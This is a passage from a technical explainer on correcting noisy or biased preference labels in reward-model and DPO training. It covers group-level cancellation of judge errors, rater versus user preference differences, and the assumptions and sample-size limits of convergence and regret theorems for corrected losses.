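An average can be correct even when the estimate is wrong for every group in it. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English and 10% are in another language. The judge picks the first response 2 percentage points too often in English and 18 percentage points too rarely in the other language. These errors cancel, so the judge's overall average is correct, and comparing it with the human average would not reveal the errors.

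The corrected loss handles this better than a corrected win rate, because it corrects each pair's own margin. It is unbiased at every fixed parameter setting, including settings that treat the two languages differently, so a reward model that can distinguish the languages will tend to learn the right preference in each. However, only 20 of the 200 human labels are in the smaller language. If the noise per label is the same as in the running example, the corrected win rate for that language has a standard error of about nine points. Matching the overall precision of 2.8 points would take 200 labels in that language, or 2,000 labels in total if the developer draws prompts at random. Setting a quota for each language would take far fewer labels, provided the developer weights them accordingly.

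Preferences can also differ between groups of people. Suppose 70% of the raters come from a group in which 80% prefer the first response, and 30% come from a group in which 40% do. Overall, 68% of the raters prefer the first response. If users are split equally between the two groups, only 60% of users prefer it, so an unbiased estimate for the raters is eight percentage points too high for the users. Weighting the raters to match the users corrects the average, but a single reward still favours the first response for everyone, including the 60% of the second group who prefer the other one. Ma and colleagues developed their method because most alignment work optimises for an average user in this way.

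### What the convergence theorems add

Unbiasedness describes the loss only at fixed parameter settings. Zhang and colleagues go further and prove that training with their corrected loss is consistent, meaning that the setting it selects approaches the best one as the number of human labels grows without limit. They divide the set of possible parameters into finitely many small regions. The corrected loss converges to the true loss at the centre of each region, because the centre is a fixed setting. A smoothness condition, which limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, extends this convergence to the rest of the region.

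The theorem assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded set, which also keeps the margins from growing without limit, and that training finds the overall minimum. It doesn't give the number of labels required. In standard bounds of this kind, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. Since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, the labels needed grow roughly in proportion to the parameters. The theorem is therefore little reassurance for a model with three billion parameters and a few thousand human labels.

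Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give an explicit rate for rDPO. The error in the trained parameters is at most of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)]·√(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of labelled pairs. With 40% flips, the first factor is 5, so a developer needs 25 times as many labels as with clean data. The result applies to log-linear policies, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network, and it requires the responses in the data to cover the range of features well. It also assumes a known flip rate, which the researchers tune by cross-validation in practice. Even for a last layer with 3,000 weights, 1,000 labels give √(d/n) = 1.7, which is probably too large to be informative.

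Xia and colleagues prove a regret bound for DDPO that replaces d with the VC index, a measure of how flexible a class of policies is. They require that the policies can represent the true reward, and they assume that this index is finite. For neural networks, the index usually grows with the number of parameters, so the bound has the same weakness. Pham and colleagues make a similar assumption for DeDPO. Their theorem also requires smooth models and a judge trained on data independent of the preference pairs.

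All these results take human preferences as the target, so they don't protect against misled raters. Regret bounds also apply to the average over prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy with a regret of 0.01 could be slightly worse than the best policy on every prompt, or match it on 99% of prompts and fail completely on the rest.
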